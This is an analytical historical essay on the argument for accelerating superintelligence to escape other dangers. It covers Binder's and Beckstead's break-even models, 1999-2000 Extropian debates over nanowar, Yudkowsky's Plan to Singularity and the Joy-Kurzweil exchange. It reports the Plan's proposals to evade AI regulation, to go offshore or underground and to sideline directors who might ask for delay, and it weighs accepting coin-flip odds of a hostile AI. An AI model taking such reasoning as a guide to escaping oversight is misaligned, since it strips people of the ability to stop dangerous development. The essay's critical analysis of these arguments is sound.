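# The case for speeding up AI to escape other dangers, from the 1990s to 2026

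## The argument and its premises

Since the 1990s, some writers on technology have argued that humanity should build advanced artificial intelligence sooner rather than later because it would protect people from other dangers. The argument first concerned self-copying nanomachines, and its latest version concerns ageing and disease. Its supporters have included members of the Extropian mailing list, an early internet forum for enthusiasts of radical technology; the founders of the Singularity Institute, which began in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI; and followers of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a form of the argument in his early work on existential risk and returned to the question in 2026 on different grounds.

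Proponents argue that humanity already has several ways to destroy itself, and that each year brings another chance that one of them will happen. An AI far more intelligent than any person, and on humanity's side, could prevent most of them. Building it is dangerous too, but someone will do it eventually, and humanity will face that danger once, whether in ten years or in fifty. Proponents conclude that delay prolongs exposure to the other dangers and brings little benefit. People who work on AI safety usually reply that delay would bring a large benefit, because researchers could use the time to learn how to make the AI safe.

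### Existential, state and step risks

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The standard definition of existential risk comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan because, though terrible, it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. His definition refers to intelligent life from Earth rather than to humans, so a reader could count a thriving machine civilisation with no people in it as survival. Bostrom's own list of existential risks suggests otherwise, since it includes a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind.

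Whether delay increases the danger depends on the kind of risk. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, credits the distinction between two kinds to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, and it accumulates over time. If nobody works on deflection, for example, a large asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from making a change, and its size does not in general depend on how long the change takes. People therefore have some reason to leave a dangerous state quickly, but no general reason to hurry or delay a dangerous step. Those who want AI sooner treat the arrival of superintelligence as a step that would take humanity out of many dangerous states at once.

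The entry associates state risks with nature and step risks with human technology. This association is loose, because nuclear war would result from human technology, yet its risk accumulates for as long as the arsenals exist. Inventing a new weapon, by contrast, is itself a step, and speeding up AI helps against it only if the AI arrives first.

The background hazard is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from all causes other than the arrival of superintelligence. Combining asteroids, wars and pathogens into one number is crude, but the argument requires such a number.

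### Six premises

The argument depends on these claims:

1. Other dangers to humanity are large, and they last until something ends them.
2. Advanced AI would end those dangers or cut them greatly.
3. Humanity must face AI's own danger sooner or later.
4. Waiting does not lower that danger fast enough to pay for the delay.
5. Deliberate effort can bring AI forward in time.
6. The aim is the survival of the species or of intelligence, or else the lives of people now alive.

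The argument needs both premise 1 and premise 2, because a large danger gives no reason to hurry if AI cannot reduce it or if it will soon fade by itself. Premise 3 rules out the option of never building superintelligence. Most of the disagreement with AI safety researchers is over premise 4, because someone can accept all the others and still conclude that the world should wait.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook. If a technology arrives as soon as it is feasible, whatever anyone does, then campaigns to speed it up or slow it down are wasted effort. Both advocates and opponents of haste therefore need a version of this premise. *Differential technological development*, another post on the EA Forum, notes that Bostrom considered the fatalist view and rejected it.

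The two aims in premise 6 can lead to very different conclusions. Someone who cares about the species counts only the catastrophes that would end or cripple it, while someone who cares about the people now alive also counts ordinary deaths from age and illness, which a friendly superintelligence might prevent. The second person therefore sees far more harm in each year of waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues from the interests of people now alive and likens building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

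### The break-even rule

A little calculus turns the first four premises into a test. Damon Binder, a physicist who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and posts on the EA Forum as djbinder, set out the model in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human ability across the board; the model concerns systems beyond that level.)

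Call the background hazard h. If h stays constant, the chance that humanity lasts T years without superintelligence is e^(−hT), which is compound interest run backwards. At 0.2% a year, for instance, the chance of lasting 50 years is about 90%. Call p(T) the chance that a superintelligence launched at time T is fatal. Humanity comes through if it lasts until the launch and then survives the launch, so the chance of coming through is

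W(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T)).

Delay shrinks the left-hand factor. If safety research is getting anywhere, delay also enlarges the right-hand one. The rate at which W changes with T shows which effect is winning:

W′(T) = e^(−hT) × [−p′(T) − h(1 − p(T))].

The term in front of the bracket is always positive, so only the bracket matters, and waiting improves humanity's chances as long as

−p′(T) > h(1 − p(T)).

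Waiting is worthwhile as long as p falls each year by more than h(1 − p). We multiply h by (1 − p) because a catastrophe during the wait changes the outcome only if humanity would have survived the launch. If the launch had a one-half chance of killing everyone, half of the futures lost while waiting would have been lost anyway.

Two invented cases illustrate the sizes involved. In the first, the background hazard h is 0.2% a year and the danger p of launching today is 10%. Then h(1 − p) is 0.002 × 0.9, or 0.0018, so a year's delay reduces the total risk if it lowers p by more than 0.18 percentage points, from 10% to just under 9.82%. This is a modest requirement for a research field, which would have to remove about 1.8% of the existing danger in a year.

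If the hazard is 5% a year and the danger of launching is 50%, the same calculation gives 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so a year's delay must lower p by more than about 2.5 points. (The exact figure for a full year is nearer 2.6, because the rule describes an instant.) Anyone who holds these numbers thinks that a world without superintelligence has an even chance of ending within 14 years, and so has reason to hurry. That reason comes entirely from h. For a given h, a more dangerous AI reduces the improvement in p needed to justify delay, since there is less to lose by waiting.

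Binder also derives an upper limit on how long a delay can be worthwhile. Even if waiting made AI perfectly safe, W could never exceed e^(−hT), so a delay cannot be worthwhile once e^(−hT) falls below the chance of surviving a launch today. This happens after about 53 years if the annual hazard is 0.2% and the initial danger is 10%, and after about 14 years if they are 5% and 50%.

By the same reasoning, if the background hazard never drops below some fixed level, humanity is certain to die out eventually, and any launch, however dangerous, is better than never launching. Within the model, this replaces premise 3, because nobody has to show that AI is inevitable, only that refusing it forever is fatal. But if people could bring the hazard down towards zero by other means, such as disarmament or better medicine, the result would no longer hold.

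In the model, how long humanity should wait depends on how quickly safety improves. If research removes a constant fraction r of the remaining danger p each year, the rule is to launch once p has fallen to h/(h + r), where h is the background hazard. Binder tries a 10% yearly improvement and a background hazard of 0.1%, which gives a threshold of about 1%. Starting from a danger of 50%, it would take about 39 years to reach that threshold. Ordinary inputs can therefore lead to decades of delay, even though the model seems built to justify haste. Binder, however, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

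In the same formula, h is larger for a state that fears for its own survival than for humanity as a whole. If the state puts its yearly chance of destruction at 1%, its threshold is about 9%, while humanity's is 1%. A new safety technique that cut the danger from 15% to 8% would then tempt that government to launch decades too early from everyone else's point of view. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques can sometimes raise existential risk.

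### An earlier version with survey numbers

In *Differential Technological Development*, Beckstead (2015), who worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, asked how much AI's own risk could rise before it cancelled the benefit of getting AI early. Beckstead used the median estimates of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spread evenly from 2015 to 2100, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 a year. Bringing AI forward by one year therefore lowers the total risk unless it adds more than 0.16 points to the risk from AI, an increase of about 3.3% in that risk.

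The argument depends on how much risk each lost year of safety research adds. In Beckstead's illustration, 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each lost year then adds 0.125 percentage points of risk, and speeding up is slightly safer overall. If the halving takes 15 years instead, each lost year adds 0.167 points, and delay is slightly safer. Nobody knows the true figure that accurately. The balance between the two kinds of danger matters even more. If AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, a 0.12% increase in its risk is enough to cancel the gain from a year's speed-up. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey and called the net effect unclear. That seems right, which would make it a mistake for either side to treat the answer as obvious.

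### What the rule takes for granted

The largest assumption, which both models make, is that a successful launch removes the background hazard. This can be defended almost by definition, because an aligned superintelligence (one that reliably pursues what humanity intends) is not itself a threat and is clever enough to deal with the others. But even a system clever enough to stop a war might not be in a position to do so. Governments that distrust the system or its owners might fight to keep their weapons out of its reach, or attack before it is finished. Beckstead expected the effect to vary by danger, and thought that biological weapons might become much less threatening while nuclear weapons could still do enormous damage.

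If AI removes only a share s of the background hazard, then over any fixed stretch of years the yearly reduction in p needed to justify waiting falls from h(1 − p) to sh(1 − p). In the milder example, if AI removes half of the hazard, a delay has to lower p by only 0.09 percentage points a year instead of 0.18. If superintelligence brings lasting new dangers as large as the old ones it removes, s is zero, and any progress in safety justifies waiting.

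Treating h as constant is another simplification. A delay adds only the hazard from the years it lasts, so a high total for the whole century is a poor guide to how much risk the delay adds. Beckstead gives the case of atomically precise manufacturing, a technology for building things atom by atom. In his example, it would arrive in 2060 and AI in 2050. Moving AI forward to 2045 would not reduce the danger from this technology, because AI was going to arrive first anyway.

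The rule also covers only the next step, so anyone who applies it to a single year can miss an improvement that takes longer to arrive, as research results often do. For example, p might stay at 50% for five years while researchers lay foundations, then drop to 10%, with a background hazard of 1% a year. Because p is not falling at first, the rule favors launching at once, which gives a 50% chance of survival. Waiting five years gives 86%.

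The chance of disaster, p, also depends on more than the date AI arrives. Beckstead points out that faster progress could change which country gets advanced AI first, how tense the world is at the time, and how much computing power is already available to the new system. Bringing AI forward a year through patient research would carry a quite different risk from doing so through an arms race.

Finally, the formula treats every survival as equally good. Binder acknowledges this, and sets aside futures with suffering on a vast scale. This may be acceptable to someone who only wants the species to survive, but it is much harder to accept for someone who cares whether people go on governing themselves, because a launch that left everyone alive under a permanent dictatorship would count as a success.

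## Racing nanotechnology: the Extropians and the Singularity Institute, 1990–2001

The argument developed on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s. Its members were transhumanists, people who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) calls the list the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism and names Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky among its most influential participants. They took two ideas from earlier writers.

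Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, set out the idea of the Singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". He expected the event between 2005 and 2030. He thought it would be abrupt because minds greater than ours would speed up progress, including by making still greater minds in still less time. He asked whether people could avoid this or, failing that, steer it so that they survived.

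The other idea was molecular nanotechnology. In the book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He also warned that if these replicators escaped, they could consume the living world, a danger that became known as "gray goo". "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers," he wrote, in a passage that Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology theorist, quotes in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000).

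### Why war seemed worse than grey goo

In January 1999, in a thread called *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky, then 19, told the list that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive and that someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo. Billy Brown, another member, replied that the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promoted Drexler's ideas, had thought a good deal about how to avoid such accidents. Yudkowsky (1999) answered that defences might stop malfunctioning assemblers but that military replicators, "red goo", would win every time. He thought the fear of retaliation that had prevented nuclear war would not help either. Nanoweapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones, a country could develop them with less warning to others, they would reward a first strike more, and there would be more to gain from using them. He added that nuclear powers that felt threatened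 might attack before a rival's nanoweapons were ready.

He took these points from the one analysis he thought halfway sane, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper by M. A. Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that self-copying factories would end the stalemate that nuclear weapons had produced. A country with such factories could multiply its arsenal quickly and at little cost, so any country that started late would soon be helpless, and every government would feel pressure to start first. Gubrud added that nobody could be confident of retaliating with secret, untested weapons, and that older weapons, including nuclear missiles, might become vulnerable. He also argued that once large forces faced each other at close range, at sea and in space, the side that struck first would have the advantage.

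Gubrud's paper is hard to use as support for hurrying AI, however, because he named military production run by advanced AI, along with self-copying nanomachines, as a cause of the same instability. He proposed arms control and inspection, leading eventually to a single international security system, though he did not expect this to be easy. On his analysis, the case for hurrying AI would depend at least partly on which government owned it.

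Brown (1999) agreed that military use differed from accidents, and thought the outcome depended on the order of inventions. If engineers had software that could design machines by itself well before the first assembler existed, whoever first turned nanotechnology to military use would have a few weeks' lead, enough to dominate the world. Brown doubted that the leader would act decisively, and so expected a very short arms race and a war with few survivors. If the software and primitive nanotechnology arrived together, there would be time for politics to adjust and a good chance of peace. Speeding up AI could therefore bring about the war Brown feared, since an AI project might produce this sort of design software but fall short of superintelligence.

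By November 1999 Yudkowsky had stopped worrying about accidental gray goo. He wrote that any half-sane designer could build systems that were not vulnerable to it. He worried instead about "nanowar", because histories of the two world wars had convinced him that states would develop the weapons and then use them. Freitas's paper supported his view of accidents. Freitas concluded that machines able to eat the biosphere would take a long and deliberate effort to build and were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". In a May 2000 thread on the list, called *Freitas on Gray Goo*, one member objected that even if every detail of the paper was right, people might still blow themselves up before goo became possible.

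### The thread of March 1999

The fullest early debate took place in a thread called *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky opened with what he called a very practical theory, that without some kind of transhuman intelligence very soon, "we're dead meat". His figures survive in a reply by den Otter (1999), a member who quoted them at length. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it", and probably less. He put the most realistic date for a seed AI to pass human level at 2020, but expected nanowar before 2015. His most optimistic date for his own planned seed AI, Elisson, was 2006, and his earliest date for nanowar was 2003. War came first on both the realistic dates and the earliest ones, so he was hoping for a fast AI project and a slow arms race.

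Yudkowsky (1999) thought it was "a fifty-fifty coinflip" whether superintelligent beings, which the list called "Powers", would treat humanity well. He still wanted to take that chance because he thought it was an order of magnitude larger than the chance of all other good outcomes combined.

These numbers fit the break-even rule quite well. A 30% chance of surviving the 21 years to 2020 corresponds to a steady background hazard of about 5.7% a year. If launching AI had even odds of going well, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the danger from AI by about 2.9 percentage points, which is demanding but not absurd for a new field. Yudkowsky, however, did not think the hazard was steady. He saw little danger of extinction until nanoweapons existed and an enormous danger straight afterwards, so AI had to arrive before they did. Delay would add almost no risk while that deadline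 was far off, but he thought it might be only four years away, so the practical advice was still to hurry.

The more important assumption was that waiting would not improve the odds of a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that morality is objective, in which case a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover it and act on it whatever its programmers had intended. Research cannot change whether morality is objective. He had also told Brown in January that keeping an AI sane was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things, and that he had already written down most of the major precautions in his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. If waiting does not lower the danger, the rule recommends launching at once whenever the background hazard is above zero, even if the AI is very likely to be hostile. Yudkowsky likewise concluded in the thread that creating an AI Power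 as fast as possible was the better bet "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

Den Otter disagreed on nearly everything. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated the Powers, next to whom people would be monkeys with fancy toys. If war threatened, he proposed escaping on a spacecraft that could keep its passengers alive for ten years or so, or to a basic colony on Mars, while research continued on "uploading", the copying of a human mind into a computer. He would accept a Singularity only if he became a Power himself. Any other Power would have him completely at its mercy, so he thought a rational person should delay the Singularity, almost whatever the consequences, until he could take part.

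Yudkowsky replied that a Mars colony had effectively no chance of working and that den Otter's ambition was self-defeating. He argued that if Powers are dangerous to everyone else, only the first person to become one benefits, so each would-be Power has reason to sabotage the others. He put any one person's chance of winning at no more than one in a hundred. Uploading would also need nanotechnology far more advanced than one man would need to destroy the world, and he gave 2040 as the realistic date and 2025 as the earliest. Den Otter offered a partial answer to another member, Michael Lorrey, suggesting that a small group could pool its wealth and upload simultaneously under contract. He rejected Lorrey's proposal to screen candidates with lie detectors, because the rich would never submit to it and because even the most altruistic person might change beyond recognition on becoming a Power.

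When the two resumed their quarrel in January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) pointed out that this last worry counts against den Otter too. A transformation that could erase a person's concern for others could also erase his concern for himself, so being first was no protection. Den Otter had by then said that, without hard data, one must assume a 50% chance that AIs would cause human extinction, to which Yudkowsky replied, "That's good enough for me!"

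Billy Brown also wanted AI quickly, but for nearly opposite reasons. Brown (1999) thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving the new technologies even without an early seed AI, and saw little chance of a bad Singularity. If improving intelligence was easy, he thought, a seed AI would move through nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed, and he could not imagine it caring about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". If it was hard, a whole society of improving minds would emerge, with no single ruler. He wanted to hurry because people were dying, and the longer practical immortality took, the more of them would miss it. The list therefore already had an argument for speed that did not depend on any threat to the species.

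Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, replied to Brown in three lines, asking why the AI would not want the atoms. If it was even slightly better off with them, Bostrom (1999) wrote, everyone might die, unless people had first been "wise enough to make sure that the power is ethical". Brown's argument had relied on the AI having no great need of human matter. Bostrom's point was that a small need would be enough, because the AI would have no reason to spare people unless somebody had given it one. His condition about wisdom is also the closest the thread comes to questioning whether the odds of a good outcome are fixed. If wisdom beforehand affects the outcome, time to acquire it has some value.

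Some people rejected the terms of the debate. Lyle Burkhead told the participants that they were as out of touch with reality as Scientologists. Burkhead (1999) also quoted a milder criticism from Anders Sandberg, who thought that talk of Powers lacked "calibration", or checking against how things usually go. Sandberg argued that technology does not necessarily jump, that economics is always involved, and that when one group has some know-how, others are usually close behind. If he was right, neither the first nanoweapon nor the first seed AI would quickly decide the world's future, and it was misleading to describe their development as a race with one winner.

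### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced to the list *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a document of about 400 kilobytes that turned the argument into a plan of action. The announcement gave a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon". The document defined winning as creating an AI, and not losing as doing so before nanotechnology arrived. He kept revising it until April 2001.

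The target came from a method of dating that he called "Current Rate No Singularity", or CRNS. A CRNS date is the year in which a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, nobody made a special effort, and none of the other technologies on the list had arrived to help. He offered these as his best guesses:

| Technology | CRNS date |
| --- | --- |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 |
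| Adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Headbands joining a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

Yudkowsky meant the dates for comparison. They put AI ten years behind nanotechnology, so its development had to be sped up by at least ten years. He thought this plausible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up, so he dismissed it as a way to win the race. He therefore set a deadline of 2010 for the seed AI, but preferred 2005. He admitted that nobody could count on finishing by 2005, but thought it was also unsafe to assume there would be time until 2020.

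The case for racing depended on when nanotechnology would arrive. In a 1995 magazine interview, Drexler predicted 2015. Yudkowsky combined this with other experts' guesses into a probability curve, with a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020 and a midpoint of 2012. He later moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier, citing reported breakthroughs and new investment. Nobody had built a Drexler-style assembler by 2020. A 95% interval should miss one time in twenty, so one miss does not prove the method bad, but the direction of the miss matters because the forecast was too early. If the project had met its target, it would have accepted even odds of an AI disaster to avoid a war fought with nanotechnological weapons that still did not exist a decade later.

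The Plan relied on the methods of the dot-com boom. It argued that a private team would be too slow, so AI had to grow as the Web had. Volunteers would write an open-source framework called Aicore, as they had written the Linux operating system. Early versions would be tools rather than minds, and would help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. Yudkowsky reckoned that information technology made up half of American capital spending, so even a modest saving would support an industry. Companies would then improve the tools for profit. Because the tools worked on source code, each improvement would also be a step towards an AI that could rewrite its own code. Finally, a well-funded group would build Elisson and run it on rented supercomputers.

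Yudkowsky's evidence that this could work was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had found new ideas in areas from games to chip design. Yudkowsky regarded it as the only real attempt at a complete artificial mind. He thought $100,000 would be enough to begin. With $100 million to $1 billion, he wrote, the project should definitely reach the Singularity and might beat the deadline.

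Some of this help would also have benefited nanotechnology. The Plan called for continued steady improvement in chips and for cheaper, better engineering software, both of which would be useful to people designing nanomachines.

Yudkowsky expected opposition and planned to get around it. He wrote that supporters should be ready to "move against attempts to regulate the development of AI, or evade those regulations". He thought an enforceable American ban was unlikely unless the Singularity became a big public issue, but he still wanted the project to keep copies of its work in several offshore locations and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If that failed, it might have to go underground, with anonymous contributors submitting encrypted code. He had already abandoned an earlier plan to run the final program across the Internet, partly because regulators would have been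 tempted to target it. He thought the easiest path was for politicians and television to take no interest at all, but he doubted that this would last.

He was just as worried about interference from inside. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is nearly ready and the institute's own directors lose their nerve, or start demanding unworkable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He argued that choosing the AI's goals was an engineering question and should be left to the engineers, because someone who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal. Since the code was open, the engineers could always take it and leave. This arrangement protects the project from ignorant meddling but not from the engineers' own mistakes, and it removes the people best placed to ask for a delay.

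### The arithmetic of a choice

An appendix to the Plan explains how to choose between futures. The method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability under a given action, add up the results, and pick the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, one action carries a 30% chance of nanowar and a 50% chance of a Singularity, while the other carries a 20% chance of nanowar and a 45% chance of a Singularity.

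He did not say which was better. The answer also depends on how bad nanowar would be compared with how good a Singularity would be. Let a Singularity be worth 1, nanowar −c, and every other future 0. The first action is then worth 0.50 − 0.30c and the second 0.45 − 0.20c, so the first is better only if c is less than 0.5. Someone who thinks nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good should therefore choose the second, despite its lower chance of a Singularity.

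This calculation assumes that every Singularity is good, but on Yudkowsky's coin flip, half are not. If a hostile Power is exactly as bad as nanowar, a Singularity is worth (1 − c)/2 on average. The totals become 0.25 − 0.55c for the first action and 0.225 − 0.425c for the second, so the first is better only if c is less than one fifth, and doubts about the AI make the cautious choice easier to justify.

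The "other" futures make up 20% of the total under the first action and 35% under the second, and Yudkowsky did not believe they could last. He wrote that life as we know it "ends either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". If a fraction q of these futures eventually reaches a Singularity and the rest end in ruin, the total chance of a Singularity is 0.50 + 0.20q under the first action and 0.45 + 0.35q under the second. The second is therefore better whenever q is above one third. In March 1999, Yudkowsky put humanity's chances at 30% at most. Using 0.3 for q gives totals of 56% and 55.5%, which are nearly equal. His own rule was not to use the method to decide when the answer is this sensitive to small changes.

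Yudkowsky said that he had never done the calculations. He relied on rough comparisons and on the rule "Don't toast the planet", which took priority over them. The example still shows that an argument for haste requires a belief that the undecided futures are mostly doomed.

### If nanotechnology came first

By the later revisions, Yudkowsky feared that the deadline might be closer to 2005 than 2010, so the Plan includes fallbacks. One was a set of survival stations in space where people could live indefinitely and raise new generations, out of the line of fire. Nine months before he published the Plan, he had told den Otter that a Mars colony was hopeless but that a space habitat might support itself with nanotechnology, and the stations were habitats of this kind. Engineers would design them in advance and launch them in the short gap between the first assemblers and the first nanoweapons.

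He put more faith in a "brute-force" seed AI. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had made up for its lack of understanding by examining far more moves. He thought a crude seed AI might do the same on computers built with nanotechnology. The project would write the AI beforehand and keep on good terms with Zyvex, a company trying to make assemblers, to get the hardware early. If that failed, someone might attach nanodevices to a human brain to amplify it. If the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, he expected that people would survive, perhaps in Australia, and face the same race again ten to fifty years later. Time capsules could preserve what was known about AI for them.

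Other members looked for ways to prevent the war. A March 2000 message called *Nanomilitary policy* suggested treating nanowarfare from the start as something like germ warfare. Armies might grow tanks out of local mud, but pouring grey goo on an enemy would be unacceptable. A member who signed as Robert thought that abundance would remove the motives for fighting. He thought the obvious answer to the dispute over Taiwan was to use nanotechnology to build a second Taiwan and move everybody there. Gubrud had expected nanotechnology to create new motives for fighting, because new machines would open up the oceans, Antarctica and space, and governments would compete to claim them.

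Yudkowsky (2000) wished the peacemakers luck but called their task hopeless in the long run. He asked them to delay the war until a couple of years after nanocomputers were invented, to speed up the development of nanocomputers as much as possible, and to get the machines to a few AI researchers, including him. He wrote that with 10^21 operations per second he could probably force a seed AI into existence, and that with 10^24 he could evolve a population of them. This fallback meant accelerating part of the technology that the main plan was meant to beat. It also meant less control over the result, because a programmer who evolves minds by trial and error knows less about their goals than one who designs them.

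### The Singularity Institute

Together with the Plan, Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles*, which gave the name Singularitarian to supporters who believed that creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and worked to that end. The Plan also called for a nonprofit organisation to pay for the work. Yudkowsky did not want to found it himself, because he thought he lacked the personality for it and regarded building the AI as his job. But according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in a 2024 account of its history that its original goal was to accelerate to smarter-than-human AI "as quickly as possible", an aim it later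 reversed.

The new institute soon set aside much of the Plan. In a note at the top of the revised text, Yudkowsky explained that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to build one with fewer resources, and that the AI industry might be unnecessary. The institute no longer intended to develop its AI as open source, though he kept the old strategy as a fallback. The change made the project smaller and easier to keep quiet. It also weakened his safeguard against bad directors, because engineers who quit could not so easily take the code with them if it was not public.

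### How the case stands on the six premises

The danger in premise 1 was very large, and nearly all of it came from a single weapon that did not yet exist. Inventing that weapon would move the world into a state of extreme danger. Yudkowsky did not expect nuclear war to wipe out humanity, and he gave accidents little weight, so without the weapon the case for hurry mostly disappears.

Premise 2 was true by definition, because the Plan's goal was "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe". An AI too weak to stop a war would not have counted as success. But the premise ignores the risk of war before such an AI exists. If governments would launch nuclear missiles at the mere prospect of a rival's nanoweapons, they might do the same at the prospect of a rival's superintelligence. Yudkowsky's hope of finishing quickly and quietly was in effect his answer to this risk, and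 it would have been a better answer for a small private team than for a worldwide industry.

He fully accepted premise 3 and believed that someone would eventually write an AI as long as intelligence survived in the Solar System. Den Otter agreed that people would either destroy themselves or meet something smarter, and disputed only who should go first.

Premise 4 is the weak point, because Yudkowsky argued at length that delay was harmful but hardly argued that it was useless. He treated the AI's character partly as a fact about morality yet to be discovered and partly as a problem that competent programmers would solve along the way. Nobody on the list had an estimate of how much ten more years of study might improve the odds, and in the March 1999 thread only Bostrom suggested, in a single clause, that anyone should want one.

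The Plan is in tension with itself on premise 5. It depends on bringing AI forward by ten years or more, but Yudkowsky's rules for altering the future include "Clemmensen's Law", named after another writer. Under this law, anything less than a radical change would hardly affect the date of the Singularity, and a radical change would probably delay it. Yudkowsky took this as a warning against political schemes and exempted investment in technology. He may be right, but the law as he quoted it does not include that exemption.

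The aim in premise 6 was the survival of intelligence. Yudkowsky defined failure as an event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. He added that most supporters wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible, and that billions of deaths would "probably" be at least a partial failure. If his definition is read literally, an AI that killed everyone and carried on by itself would not be a complete failure, since intelligent life would remain. This makes the coin flip easier to accept, because only nanowar would end all intelligent life. It also explains why he refused, in the 1999 thread and again in the Plan, to insist on a particular kind of Singularity: "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all." Den Otter, who cared about his own survival, answered that one had to be choosy, and for someone with that aim he was right. Yudkowsky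 later rejected his early work, and his website describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

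## Kurzweil's answer to Bill Joy, 2000–2012

In April 2000, three months after Yudkowsky published his Plan, a cover story in the magazine *Wired* brought the fear of self-copying machines to a much wider public. Its author was Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that new technologies might make humans extinct and called for people to give some of them up. Joy's alarm dated from a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with Ray Kurzweil, who had invented the first reading machine for the blind and was about to publish a book predicting that people would merge with intelligent machines. Joy feared much the same weapons as the Extropians did, but he listed intelligent robots among the dangers rather than the remedies.

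### Why Joy grouped three technologies

Joy treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as one problem because their products can all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but one self-copying robot can become many. The harm an attacker can do therefore no longer depends on how much they can build. Joy had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables machines. He expected runaway copying of microbes or nanomachines to do serious damage in the physical world.

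He also worried about who could cause such harm. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy thought the newer technologies would require neither rare materials nor large programmes, so one person with the right knowledge might be able to cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit.

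Joy expected computers powerful enough for human-level AI by 2030, and thought the breakthrough to assemblers would quite likely come within 20 years. For the overall danger, he cited other people's estimates. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Joy did not say what period either estimate covered, so neither can be used as a background hazard as he presented them. Leslie's estimate was for five centuries, which works out at about 0.07% a year. Yudkowsky's March 1999 guess implied 5.7% a year.

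### What relinquishment would have required

Joy considered two other remedies. One was to escape into space, but this would abandon most people, and the dangers would probably follow those who left. The other was to build shields, such as the defensive nanomachines that Drexler had proposed as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that these machines might attack the biosphere itself, and that developing any such shield would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. That left relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

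His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the international treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He argued that the Americans acted out of self-interest, because such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so they would have ended up with terrorists and hostile states.

Enforcement would have been much harder for technologies with large markets. Inspectors would have had to check companies as well as government laboratories, and computer networks as well as buildings, on a scale that Joy called unprecedented. The more that forbidden work resembled permitted work, the harder inspection would have been. Companies would have needed new protection for their trade secrets, and scientists would have had to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even when doing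 so would seriously harm them personally. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. He did not say exactly which research people should give up, and much of the later dispute was about that.

### Broad and narrow bans

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, published that October, accepted that the dangers were real, and in public debates he often defended Joy against people who thought the machines Joy feared were impossible. But he opposed giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the natural result of miniaturisation, and that many separate projects were pursuing it for different reasons. He thought a ban would drive the work underground and leave deadly expertise to the least responsible people. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, added that only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop progress in all these fields, and that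 even then secret work would favour destructive uses, because responsible scientists would lack the tools to develop defences.

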